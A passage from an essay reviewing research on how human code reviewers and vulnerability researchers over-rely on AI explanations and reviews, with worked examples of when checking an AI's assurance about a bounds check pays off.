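Psychologists explain these results in several ways, which may all be true. One explanation is that nobody can give 300 functions equal attention, so a good researcher spends her time where she expects trouble. After reading "verifying that the write stays within bounds", she expects less trouble in `write_chunk` and moves on to a function that nobody has vouched for. This is sensible if the assurance is as reliable as she assumes. It can also affect experts more than beginners, because knowing what to skip is part of an expert's skill.

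Another explanation is that considering an answer makes people look for facts that support it. Someone who considers whether nine months is the right sentence searches her memory for facts that would justify it, and those facts then come to mind more easily when she makes her own decision. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this by having legal professionals sort words as incriminating or exculpatory just after dice had set a sentencing demand. The professionals sorted incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one.

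Englich suggests that experts may find at least as many supporting reasons as other people, and possibly more, because they have seen so many similar cases. For example, a veteran told by a model that `write_chunk` stays within bounds might recall that devices of this type usually send small, fixed-size chunks, or that the calling function often limits the length first. Both reasons are plausible and support the model's account, and a beginner couldn't have come up with either. But it is still a conjecture that experts find more reasons, because the sorting experiment shows that an anchor changes which reasons come to mind, not that it does so more in experts.

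According to a rival explanation, which psychologists call scale distortion, an anchor changes how a person uses numbers but not what she believes. A judge who has heard "34 months" and means to be lenient says 20, because 20 now sounds lenient. A claim that a bounds check exists involves no such scale, so if anchors work only in this way, much of the evidence from judges and estate agents has little bearing on code. Bystranowski and colleagues think that the evidence doesn't favour either account and that each may explain part of the effect. The sorting experiment supports the explanation from reasons, at least for lawyers, but it would be a mistake to assume that the effect is the same size for researchers reading decompiled code as it is in a courtroom.

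Finally, a fluent explanation can make a reader feel she understands the code when she has only understood the explanation. A model's summary is much easier to read than decompiled code, and the relief of making sense of a function feels much the same whether or not the summary is correct. The experiments here support this only indirectly. The pathologists' confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI, and they relied on it more when they felt more confident. But they had also become more accurate, so some of that confidence was justified, and the system showed them a number and marked cells rather than prose.

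### Claims that a test could settle

Defenders of expertise can reasonably object that vulnerability researchers get faster feedback than judges or doctors. A judge can't test whether a sentence was right, and a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, but a vulnerability researcher can test a suspected bug the same day by sending the device an enormous offset. If experts go wrong mainly when feedback is slow, evidence from courts and hospitals will exaggerate the danger for security researchers.

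The objection mostly holds for alarms. No input can trigger a flaw that doesn't exist, so a researcher who tries to prove that a false alarm is real has a natural point at which to discover the mistake.

An assurance has no such point. The reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues watched dropped some of their suspicions after only reading the code, which is unavoidable when there is so much of it. Suppose a researcher reads summaries of 300 functions and has time to test 15. If she picked them at random, `write_chunk` would have a 5% chance of being tested. But she picks the functions that look most suspicious, and she has just read in the model's summary that `write_chunk` checks its bounds, so its chance is lower than 5%. She won't find out later that she chose badly.

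The experts in the other professions were also better able to check their answers than the objection assumes. The pilots had the engine instruments in front of them, and the pathologists could have zoomed in on the image and counted the cells. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists estimate because counting, though more accurate, is too slow for routine work. Half of the 38 abandoned judgements came from images with no countdown. In those cases the expert had a decisive check available and knew how to do it, but it took much longer than accepting the number on the screen.

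## The case that the task matters more than the person

A pathologist who accepts the AI's number instead of counting cells may be sensibly trading accuracy for time. People who hold the third view think most reliance on AI is this kind of trade. They expect the damage from a wrong explanation to depend mainly on how much effort it takes to check and how serious an error would be, and they expect both to vary more from task to task than from person to person.

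Some everyday users report similar habits. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact and when the answer seemed more illogical.

### When a check pays

As a rule, a check pays when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the model's claim is wrong, L is what the researcher loses by acting on a wrong claim, and C is what the check costs her.

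The hypothetical model from earlier flagged 24 of 100 functions (8 of them wrongly) and passed the other 76 (4 of them wrongly). The hours in this example are also invented. Following a false alarm to the end wastes 20 hours, and each flaw the researcher misses is a finding worth 40 hours of work to her. She can test an alarm in half an hour by sending the input it describes. Checking a function the model passed takes six hours, because she has to follow every path into it.

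| | Alarm | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is wrong | 8 in 24 (33%) | 4 in 76 (5%) |
| Loss from acting on a wrong claim | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Expected loss without a check | 6.7 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Cost of the check | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |

Testing all 24 alarms takes 12 hours and saves 160. Checking all 76 assurances would also save 160 hours, but it would take 456. So she tests every alarm, accepts every assurance, and leaves four flaws in the device. She hasn't been careless, and a more experienced colleague would make the same choice if the checks took as long.

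Checking probably doesn't take the colleague the same amount of time, though. Someone who knows integer overflows well might scan a function for sums that can wrap in 15 minutes. If the scan catches a quarter of the wrong assurances, it saves a quarter of 2.1 hours, or about half an hour per function, which is more time than it takes. A beginner who needs two hours for the same scan loses time by doing it. Expertise can therefore matter under the third view, but mostly because it makes particular checks faster.

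L also covers only the researcher's own loss, which can be much smaller than everyone else's. If criminals later use the flaw to break into thousands of devices, the owners bear the loss. If their loss is set at 1,000 hours, the expected loss from an unchecked assurance rises to about 53 hours, which easily justifies a six-hour check. The rule predicts what the researcher will do, but the owners may have good reason to want her to act differently.

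### Why assurances are harder to test

An alarm is a claim that some input makes the code misbehave. If a model's alarm is that an offset of 4,294,967,280 and a length of 32 will get past the check in `write_chunk`, the researcher can test it by sending those two numbers. An assurance covers every input and every path by which it can arrive. Testing all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs of offset and length would take more than 100 million years at 5,000 tries a second.

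One bad input can disprove an assurance that a function is sound, and a fuzzer would find one for `write_chunk` within minutes. But the researcher doesn't know in advance whether such an input exists. If the fuzzer finds nothing in an hour, the function might be sound, or it might have a flaw that only an untried input would trigger.

Alarms are quick to test only when they are specific. A vague alarm can take as long to rule out as an assurance takes to confirm. The false alarm about undersized buffers in the earlier example took two days to rule out because the model named no particular caller. Tools can also narrow the gap by making assurances quicker to check. A constraint solver, a program that analyzes all possible values of a formula at once, would find a wrapping pair for this one comparison almost immediately, if somebody thought to use it.

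The third view therefore predicts that vulnerability researchers will catch most of their commission errors but miss most of their omission errors. They discover a false alarm when they try to trigger the reported bug, but nothing prompts them to recheck a function they have accepted as safe.

The child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County showed roughly the reverse pattern: they were better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Incentives can explain this as well. A worker who had just heard an alarming call could doubt a low score with no extra work, but often needed a supervisor's approval to reject a very high one. This explanation is reasonable, but anyone who identifies the incentives after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern. Because of this weakness in the view, experiments that set the incentives beforehand deserve more weight.

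Costs may not explain the whole difference between alarms and assurances either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw a model's verdict while judging whether statements were lies. With a low-accuracy model, their answers differed from its verdict by about 22 points on average when it labeled a statement a lie, and by about 8 points when it labeled the statement true. The participants seem to have accepted reassurance more readily than accusation. This tendency may be weaker or even reverse in vulnerability researchers, because they are hoping to find something wrong.

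### Complex code and AI labels

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with code. In the study, 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. Platforms such as GitHub let reviewers accept such revisions with a single click. Singh and colleagues varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and they controlled for whether the revision was correct.

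Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. The third view predicts this, since complex code takes longer to check and a label doesn't change that work.

However, Singh and colleagues expected the effect of complexity for a somewhat different reason. They thought complex code would overload reviewers and leave them uncertain, so they would rely on rules of thumb and whatever suggestion was available. That is closer to the second view, in which ordinary judgement fails under load. A reviewer who decides a check isn't worth the time and one who is too overloaded to check will both click "accept", so their responses look the same in the experiment.

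A study of a larger group of professionals supports the result for labels. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The commit message, a short note that accompanies a change, stated whether the author had used AI. This disclosure made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. The study didn't test whether each participant had noticed the note, so some may have overlooked it.

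Engineers did rate the same code as less secure when its author was labelled a beginner than when the author was given a very senior title. The effect was small, but it counts against a strict version of the third view, because a title doesn't change the code or the work of checking it. Defenders can reply that a title affects p, the estimated chance of an error, and that beginners probably do write more bugs. But Butler and colleagues measured ratings, and a reviewer who rates code as less secure hasn't necessarily found anything wrong with it.

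AI labels do seem to affect what reviewers say they want. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-made changes without further explanation, even when automated tests had passed. The design probably exaggerates the gap, because the question about AI changes always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the evidence on labels mixed and mentions another experiment in which knowing that a model had written the code changed how developers inspected and repaired it.

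The survey found no evidence that reluctance about AI changes depended on experience in code review, and at Microsoft senior and junior reviewers responded to the author's title in much the same way. These findings concern attitudes and ratings, but when researchers have measured accuracy after wrong advice, experience has sometimes mattered a lot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. Both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. Wrong suggestions lowered the very experienced readers' accuracy by 37 percentage points, more than the 26-point gap between them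 and the inexperienced readers, so the advice had a larger effect than experience on this task, though both mattered.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

If reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, an explanation should help only when checking it is easier than doing the whole task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each participant had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn through the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

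Without the drawn path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference on either. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, presumably because following a line is much less work than solving a maze of that size. Directions in words ("left, up, right") worked worse than the drawn path and no better than no explanation. Fifteen participants saw a path that turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and they accepted no wrong suggestions.

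A model's summary of a function is more like the written directions than the drawn path, but its errors are harder to find. Anyone who followed the directions far enough would hit the wall. A summary such as "Verifying that the write stays within bounds" leaves out the step that could fail, so the reader has to go back to the code and do the original task. "Rejects the chunk if `offset + len`, added as 32-bit numbers, exceeds 4,096" is much easier to check because it includes the operation that fails, although the reader still has to know that 32-bit sums wrap.

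The maze experiments are early work that used a simulated AI and a task requiring no special knowledge. A 2025 follow-up with other simple tasks, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, supports the main result. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text, and were given suggestions that were sometimes wrong. They relied least on the wrong suggestions when they had a full explanation, somewhat more with a partial one, and most with none.

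Explanations from a language model had less encouraging results in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where participants judged whether AI answers were correct. Compared with people who had only the source document, those who also got a model's explanation relied on the answers more and missed errors as a result. The explanation came with a recommended decision, which gave them an easy way to skip the check. A different aid that made no recommendation reduced reliance, but people who used it tended to reject too many answers. A fluent explanation can therefore make an answer easier to accept without making it easier to check, and in that case the third view predicts more reliance.

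Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Shaw and Nave tested rewards with a more recent kind of assistant in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their 1,372 participants answered short reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI. Hidden instructions determined whether the AI gave right or wrong answers. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

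According to Shimabukuro's (2026) summary of the paper, people overrode 20.0% of the AI's wrong answers in the ordinary condition and 42.3% when they earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. That is a large improvement, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Either the payment was too small to make them think, or they never suspected there was anything to check. The second seems at least as likely, because consulting the AI made people more confident even when they answered wrongly.

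The third view's weakest point is that the researcher can only apply the rule with her own estimate of p, which anchoring or a fluent explanation can lower. If the assurance about `write_chunk` convinces her that an error is nearly impossible, she will skip even a one-minute check. Her choice may be consistent with the rule, but the second view explains why she made it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

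A researcher who forms her own judgement before reading the model's has already done part of the check, and the model's account can no longer anchor her. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two related ones. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

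When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, compared with 48% in the other three designs combined. But people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, compared with 27% for people in the three designs. Across all the meals, people in the three designs were no more accurate than those who saw the suggestion immediately. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so we can't tell from their results how much deciding first contributes by itself.

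This too is early work with a simulated system, and newer tests have been less favourable. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The predictions they were shown came from a real face-recognition system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants saw the system's answer with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the system's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

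Overall accuracy was about the same whether participants answered before seeing the system's answer or saw it from the start. When participants answered first and were right but the system was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time. In 26% of the cases where the system was wrong, however, their first answer contained the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Including these cases, participants ended up agreeing with about 38% of the system's wrong answers when they answered first, compared with about 28% when they saw its answer from the start. Both figures are rough because each participant met only three wrong answers per condition. Deciding first also made people stubborn. When they were wrong and the system was right, they kept their own answer 41% of the time.

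None of these participants were experts, and whether deciding first helps professionals seems to depend on the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. None of the three designs meant to make them think harder reduced bias from AI recommendations.

How much it helps the researcher to read the code before asking the model depends largely on what she finds. If she notices that `offset + len` can wrap, she does so before the model's assurance can sway her. But if she misses the overflow and decides the existing check is enough, the model's answer will repeat her mistake and seem to confirm it.

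### Better models and the errors that remain

People tend to rely more on systems that are right more often. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance on a face-matching system to its accuracy without being told how accurate it was. In a 2024 study by Kokje's group, people followed a system more when told it was more accurate, although its real accuracy hadn't changed.

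Greater reliance on a better model is reasonable, but it affects what happens to the errors that remain. Suppose that a researcher receives 1,000 assurances, and that whenever she checks a wrong one, she discovers the mistake. She checks half of the assurances from an older model and, because she trusts it more, only a tenth of those from a better one:

| Model | Wrong assurances | Share she checks | Wrong assurances she accepts |
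|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Somewhat better | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| Much better | 10 | 10% | 9 |

With either of the better models, she accepts 90% of the wrong assurances instead of 50%. The total number she accepts depends on how much the model has improved. The somewhat better model makes a quarter fewer errors but still leaves her with seven more missed flaws than the old model did. The much better one leaves her with fewer than half as many as the old model. The harm is limited in this example because the share of errors she accepts can at most double, from 50% to 100%. A model that makes less than half as many errors as the old one will therefore always leave her with fewer missed flaws, even if she stops checking.

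Even the middle row may leave her better off. She misses seven more flaws, worth 280 hours to her on the earlier assumptions, but saves 2,400 hours by doing 400 fewer six-hour checks. The device's owners get none of that saved time. The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to find. If so, her remaining checks would catch fewer of them than the table assumes.

She would need to know the model's error rate to decide how much to check, but assurances make it hard to learn. She can learn how often the model's alarms are right by testing them, but she learns nothing from an assurance she accepts without testing, so a long run of them can feel like a good record whether or not it is one. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 experiments on people working with AI and found that most also gave participants no feedback on whether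 their decisions had been correct.

She could try to measure the error rate by checking a random sample. Checking 50 assurances thoroughly would take her 300 hours, and if 1% of the assurances are wrong, she would still have a 60% chance of finding no errors.

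## What code reviewers miss after reading an AI review

A researcher who checks 50 of a model's assurances can roughly estimate how often the model is wrong, but not how reading them changed her own search. To measure that change, experimenters have to plant flaws in some code, ask two groups to review it, give only one group a model's account of the code, and count the flaws each group finds.

The most useful experiments of this kind come from code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the product and comments on anything wrong. Reviewers care about clumsy code as well as bugs, and they rarely look for an attacker's way in. But like a vulnerability researcher, they search code for mistakes without knowing how many there are. (The 385-participant experiment on complex code tested a narrower decision, whether to accept one proposed revision.)

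### Starting from ChatGPT's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. In one condition, they had no review to start from. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had written this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told participants it was automatic. Participants could delete, edit or add comments. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

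| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

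On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. (They kept 7.1 of 8.8 issues per review, which is 81%, so the 89% is probably an average of each reviewer's share.) That isn't alarming in itself, because many of the comments were reasonable and leaving one in takes no effort. People seem much choosier when they have to change the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a lower rate than for suggestions from human reviewers.

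The bigger concern is that the developers added little to ChatGPT's review. They started with the 42% of planted issues it had found and finished with 50%, the same as developers who started without one. One bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The final reviews were longer, but mostly because of minor points. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average and the other issues ChatGPT raised 1.6.

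The number of distinct lines suggests that the supplied review also affected where people looked. Each person commented on about as many lines as before, but different people now commented on the same ones. Some of this overlap is automatic, because people who keep the same supplied comments are also commenting on the same lines. The number of issues people added themselves is slightly better evidence. Subtracting the kept issues from the totals leaves about 4.7 per review for people who started from ChatGPT's review, compared with 7.7 for those who started from nothing. This comparison is also imperfect, because ChatGPT had already listed some issues that people would otherwise have reported themselves.

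Whatever its cause, the overlap matters to a team because a second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. She'll probably notice less of it if they both started from the same AI review.

### What two separate searches would find

How much should the developers have found if ChatGPT's review had not affected their search? Suppose that the model and the reader search independently, so that the reader is equally likely to find an issue whether or not the model has found it. The model misses 58% of the issues and the reader misses 50%, so both miss 0.58 × 0.50 = 29%. Together they should find

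1 − 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

which is well above the 50% that the developers actually reported.

This is only a rough benchmark. It mixes a mean (42%) with a median (50%), and it assumes each reader keeps every planted issue on ChatGPT's list. More importantly, issues that are hard for a model to find are often hard for a person too. In the extreme case, the developers would have found every issue on ChatGPT's list on their own, and the total would be 50% even if reading the list had no effect on their search.

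*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people discovered the other half later. When the agents reviewed the original changes, the best one found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The humans and that agent together found 82.1% of the bugs, compared with about 86% if they had been independent, so there was some overlap in what they missed, but not a lot. The agent did its review afterwards, so it could not have influenced the human reviewers.

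If ChatGPT and the developers overlapped to the same degree, their separate searches would together have found about 66% of the planted issues. This figure is rough too, because the two sets of bugs are quite different, but it makes complete overlap look unlikely. The most natural explanation for the 16-percentage-point shortfall is that the developers focused on ChatGPT's comments and searched the rest of the code less thoroughly.

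The experiment is too small to prove this. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from halving those odds to doubling them. Going from 50% to 66% would roughly double the odds, which is at the edge of that range. The true margin is probably wider, because the model seems to treat each issue as a separate observation even though the same person reviewed several.

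### Years of experience

Tufano and colleagues also found no significant link between years of programming experience and how many of the planted issues reviewers caught. They estimate that ten more years of experience multiplies the odds of finding an issue by about 0.84, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.3. More experienced programmers are therefore unlikely to have a large advantage on these programs.

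But this result is weaker evidence about whether expertise protects reviewers than it might seem. The researchers deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, which removes much of a specialist's advantage. They also estimated the effect of experience across all three conditions together, and that overall effect could be zero even if ChatGPT's review narrowed beginners' searches more than veterans'. To test this, they would have to compare the narrowing in the two groups, and 24 reviews per condition are far too few for that.

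Participants' confidence in their reviews was about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for every ten years of experience. The experienced judges in the sentencing experiments were also more certain.

### When a comment widens the search

An earlier experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a code change containing three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. Roughly half of the developers saw a comment from a supposed previous reviewer that correctly pointed out one of the two similar bugs. Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to help developers find the other similar bug but distract them from the different one.

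The study used two code changes. In one, the comment was about a missing check for null, a value that means "no object here" and crashes a Java program that tries to use it as an object. The null would arrive as an argument from another part of the program, and reviewers seldom check for this because they assume the calling code already has. In the other change, the comment was about a kind of bug reviewers look for anyway, a corner case where an unusual input makes the code return a wrong answer.

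| Bug that the comment pointed out | Bug still to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked null argument | Another unchecked null argument | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Unchecked null argument | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

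Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant, and it is very large. The comment reminded reviewers of a kind of mistake they knew about but weren't looking for. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as helpful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs.

The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second half is less so because the groups were small. People who saw a comment found the unrelated bug less often in both code changes, 27 of 43 times compared with 30 of 42 for people who saw none. That difference could easily be chance. Spadini and colleagues also argue that any effect would be negligible even in a much larger sample, but a drop from 82% to 67% would not be negligible if it were real.

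The two experiments' findings are compatible. A single comment on one bug doesn't suggest that anyone has searched the rest of the code. ChatGPT's reviews raised nine issues on average and were presented as reviews of the whole program, so a reader could more easily mistake them for a complete search. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in the programs, the bugs and the supposed author of the comments.

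It does suggest that the wording of the first account matters. Suppose a researcher reads in a model's report that an addition in another function of the network device can wrap around. When she then opens `write_chunk`, she will probably look at `offset + len` with more suspicion. If she instead reads that `write_chunk` verifies its bounds, she has less reason to look. Either account comes first and directs her attention, but the alarm reminds her of the right kind of mistake. Spadini and colleagues tested only correct alarms, so their result doesn't show how false alarms or assurances affect reviewers.

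### Reviews shown up front or on request

One way to limit the influence of an AI review is to let the reviewer decide when to ask for it. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared two versions of a review assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One version presented a summary and possible problems before the reviewer began. The other responded only when the reviewer asked it something. The researchers included the second version partly because other work had found that highlighting some lines can make reviewers miss problems elsewhere.

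Ten employees reviewed two real code changes, one with each version, and then gave interviews. Most preferred to see the AI review up front, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred the silent version for code they knew well or when they wanted to stay in control. One engineer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. A security engineer worried about a commission error, spending hours on an idea before realising it could never work.

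Aðalsteinsson and colleagues found that people most want the AI's account first when the code is unfamiliar, which is also when they have the least knowledge to compare it with. Vulnerability researchers work with unfamiliar code for most of their day. The study did not measure how many problems people found with each version, so it can't show which works better.

Many developers no longer choose whether to review code before or after reading an AI review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an automatic reviewer comment on a change they were reviewing. Among those who answered questions about such comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, and 57% said they used them to understand the change or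 guide their attention.

Checking the AI's comments is good practice, but it only covers problems the AI raised. A reviewer could carefully verify every comment and still never read a line containing a problem the AI missed.

In the same survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviews suggest that this is partly because people trust AI to take care of the details and partly because they have too much code to read. This division of labour may be sensible, but it means a reviewer would now leave the AI to check details such as whether `offset + len` can wrap. If the AI misses the problem, she makes an omission error even though she has read no assurance that the line is safe.

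Of the developers, 78% thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% thought it had made them worse. I wouldn't put much weight on their impression, because the participants in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues also felt slightly more confident with ChatGPT's review (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.5) but found no more of the planted issues. The developers may well be right, however, because current models are much better than GPT-4.

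### Showing the AI review last

As a remedy, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own, but they did not test this. Several participants at WirelessCar independently proposed a similar approach of reviewing the code themselves first and then asking the assistant what they had missed.

A good argument for this order is that a code reviewer can keep her own list of issues and add the AI's findings to it, so the combined list will contain everything she would have found alone. On the estimates above, that could raise the share of planted issues found from 50% to about 66%. Answering first didn't improve accuracy in the face-matching experiment, but each pair of photographs there needed a single verdict, so participants had to choose between their own answer and the system's.

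*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) examines the choice of order more formally, for engineers who look for hazards in machines such as robots. In its model, reading the AI's analysis first hurts an engineer's work in four ways. She thinks in the AI's categories, spends her time verifying its findings instead of looking for new ones, and doubts any finding of her own that the AI didn't mention. Her managers also give her less time, because the AI's draft took only minutes. Doing her own analysis first removes the first two problems but leaves the others.

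This is a theory, and Siddique estimates its key quantities instead of measuring them, including the share of effort that engineers spend on verification (60% to 70%). But the remaining problems are plausible for code too. A researcher who suspects the addition in `write_chunk` and then reads a clean AI review might drop her suspicion. If she knows an AI review is coming, she might also search less carefully.

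It's also easy to get the order wrong. One WirelessCar engineer wanted to look for problems before asking the AI about them, but described starting with the AI's summary of what the code does. The misleading claim about `write_chunk` was in that kind of summary. Reverse engineers have the same problem if they consult a model as soon as they see a function. To keep the searches separate, a researcher has to read the function before any description of it. She can't do that for all 300 functions, but she could for the few that handle data from the network, where a missed flaw would matter most.

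### Experiments with security flaws

None of these experiments asked people to look for a way to break into a system. Most of the issues that Tufano and colleagues planted, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects. The longest program had 528 lines, and participants could run it along with some basic tests. A vulnerability researcher may face thousands of functions without source code, so there are many more places where she could miss a flaw.

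Experiments on security have mostly asked developers to write or repair code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a controlled experiment on patching vulnerabilities with a model's help, summarises several earlier ones. In the most relevant, by Serafini and colleagues, 76 people used a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, a hash function that has long been insecure. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' over-reliance. In another study, Steenhoek and colleagues observed 17 professional developers using an AI security plugin on their own companies' production code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. The plugin used older models, so its rate of false alarms is out of date, but bad recommendations may still affect readers in the same way.

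Experience did not help much in two more recent studies. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, and none produced a fully secure solution. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini, participants who reported previous security experience tended to write less secure code. The paper suggests overconfidence as a possible explanation, which is plausible, but the experience was self-reported and the result was unexpected, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

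These results don't apply directly to vulnerability research. People writing code are mainly trying to make it work and may not be thinking about security, while vulnerability researchers look for flaws from the start, which should make them harder to reassure. However, the code reviewers were looking for problems too, and they still added little to ChatGPT's list.

### What a better model would change

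GPT-4 is now a very old model, and its 42% is the part of the result that has aged most. Between February and July 2026 alone, the best agent tested by Yang and colleagues went from finding 47.7% of the bugs to finding 71.9%. Suppose that reviewers who start from such an agent's list behave as the developers did in 2024. Those developers added 8 percentage points out of the 58 that ChatGPT had missed, or about 14%. If reviewers now find 14% of what the agent misses, the comparison looks like this:

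| | GPT-4 in 2024 | Best agent in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42% | 72% |
| Human alone | 50% | 50% |
| Human who starts from the model's review | 50% | 76% (assumed behaviour) |
| Separate searches, combined | about 66% | 82% |

The columns come from different bugs, and the 50% for humans in the second column reflects how Yang and colleagues built their collection. Still, the finding that an AI review brings no benefit would almost certainly not hold if the study were repeated with a current model. Reviewers who started from the AI's list would do much better than those who worked without it.

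A better model would also shrink the loss from narrowing the reviewer's search, from 16 percentage points to about 6, because it would leave fewer bugs for her to find. Out of 100 bugs, a reviewer who starts from the AI's list would still miss 24, compared with 18 if she and the AI searched separately. She might also rely more on a better model, and then she would find less than 14% of the bugs it missed.

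How much those six bugs matter depends on what they are. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively good at catching maintainability problems and relatively bad at catching severe bugs. This suggests that a narrowed search might mostly miss problems a vulnerability researcher doesn't care about. But agents did much worse on bugs that weren't visible in the change itself and required knowledge of the wider project. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where such bugs were more common. An expert who knows the project can add the most on these bugs, so following the agent's list does the most harm there.

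The best agent commented on the file containing the bug in 91.9% of its runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 75%. In about one run in six, then, it would point a reader to the right file but the wrong problem. A researcher might investigate that problem, find it harmless and conclude that the file is fine.

Occasionally the agents gave false assurances. In one task, every model the researchers compared endorsed a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the change description. A human reviewer would have read the same text, which is one reason people and models miss some of the same bugs. In another task, the best agent cited the defective line as an example of correct code and focused on checking other parts of the file against it.

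The experiments with human reviewers provide little evidence about what happens after an AI review reports no issues in flawed code. The closest case is in the 2024 experiment, where ChatGPT's review of the Python stopwatch reported no issues although the program contained four planted ones. On average, only two people per condition reviewed each program, which is too few to tell whether a clean review made them stop looking.

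## Reverse engineers working with a model

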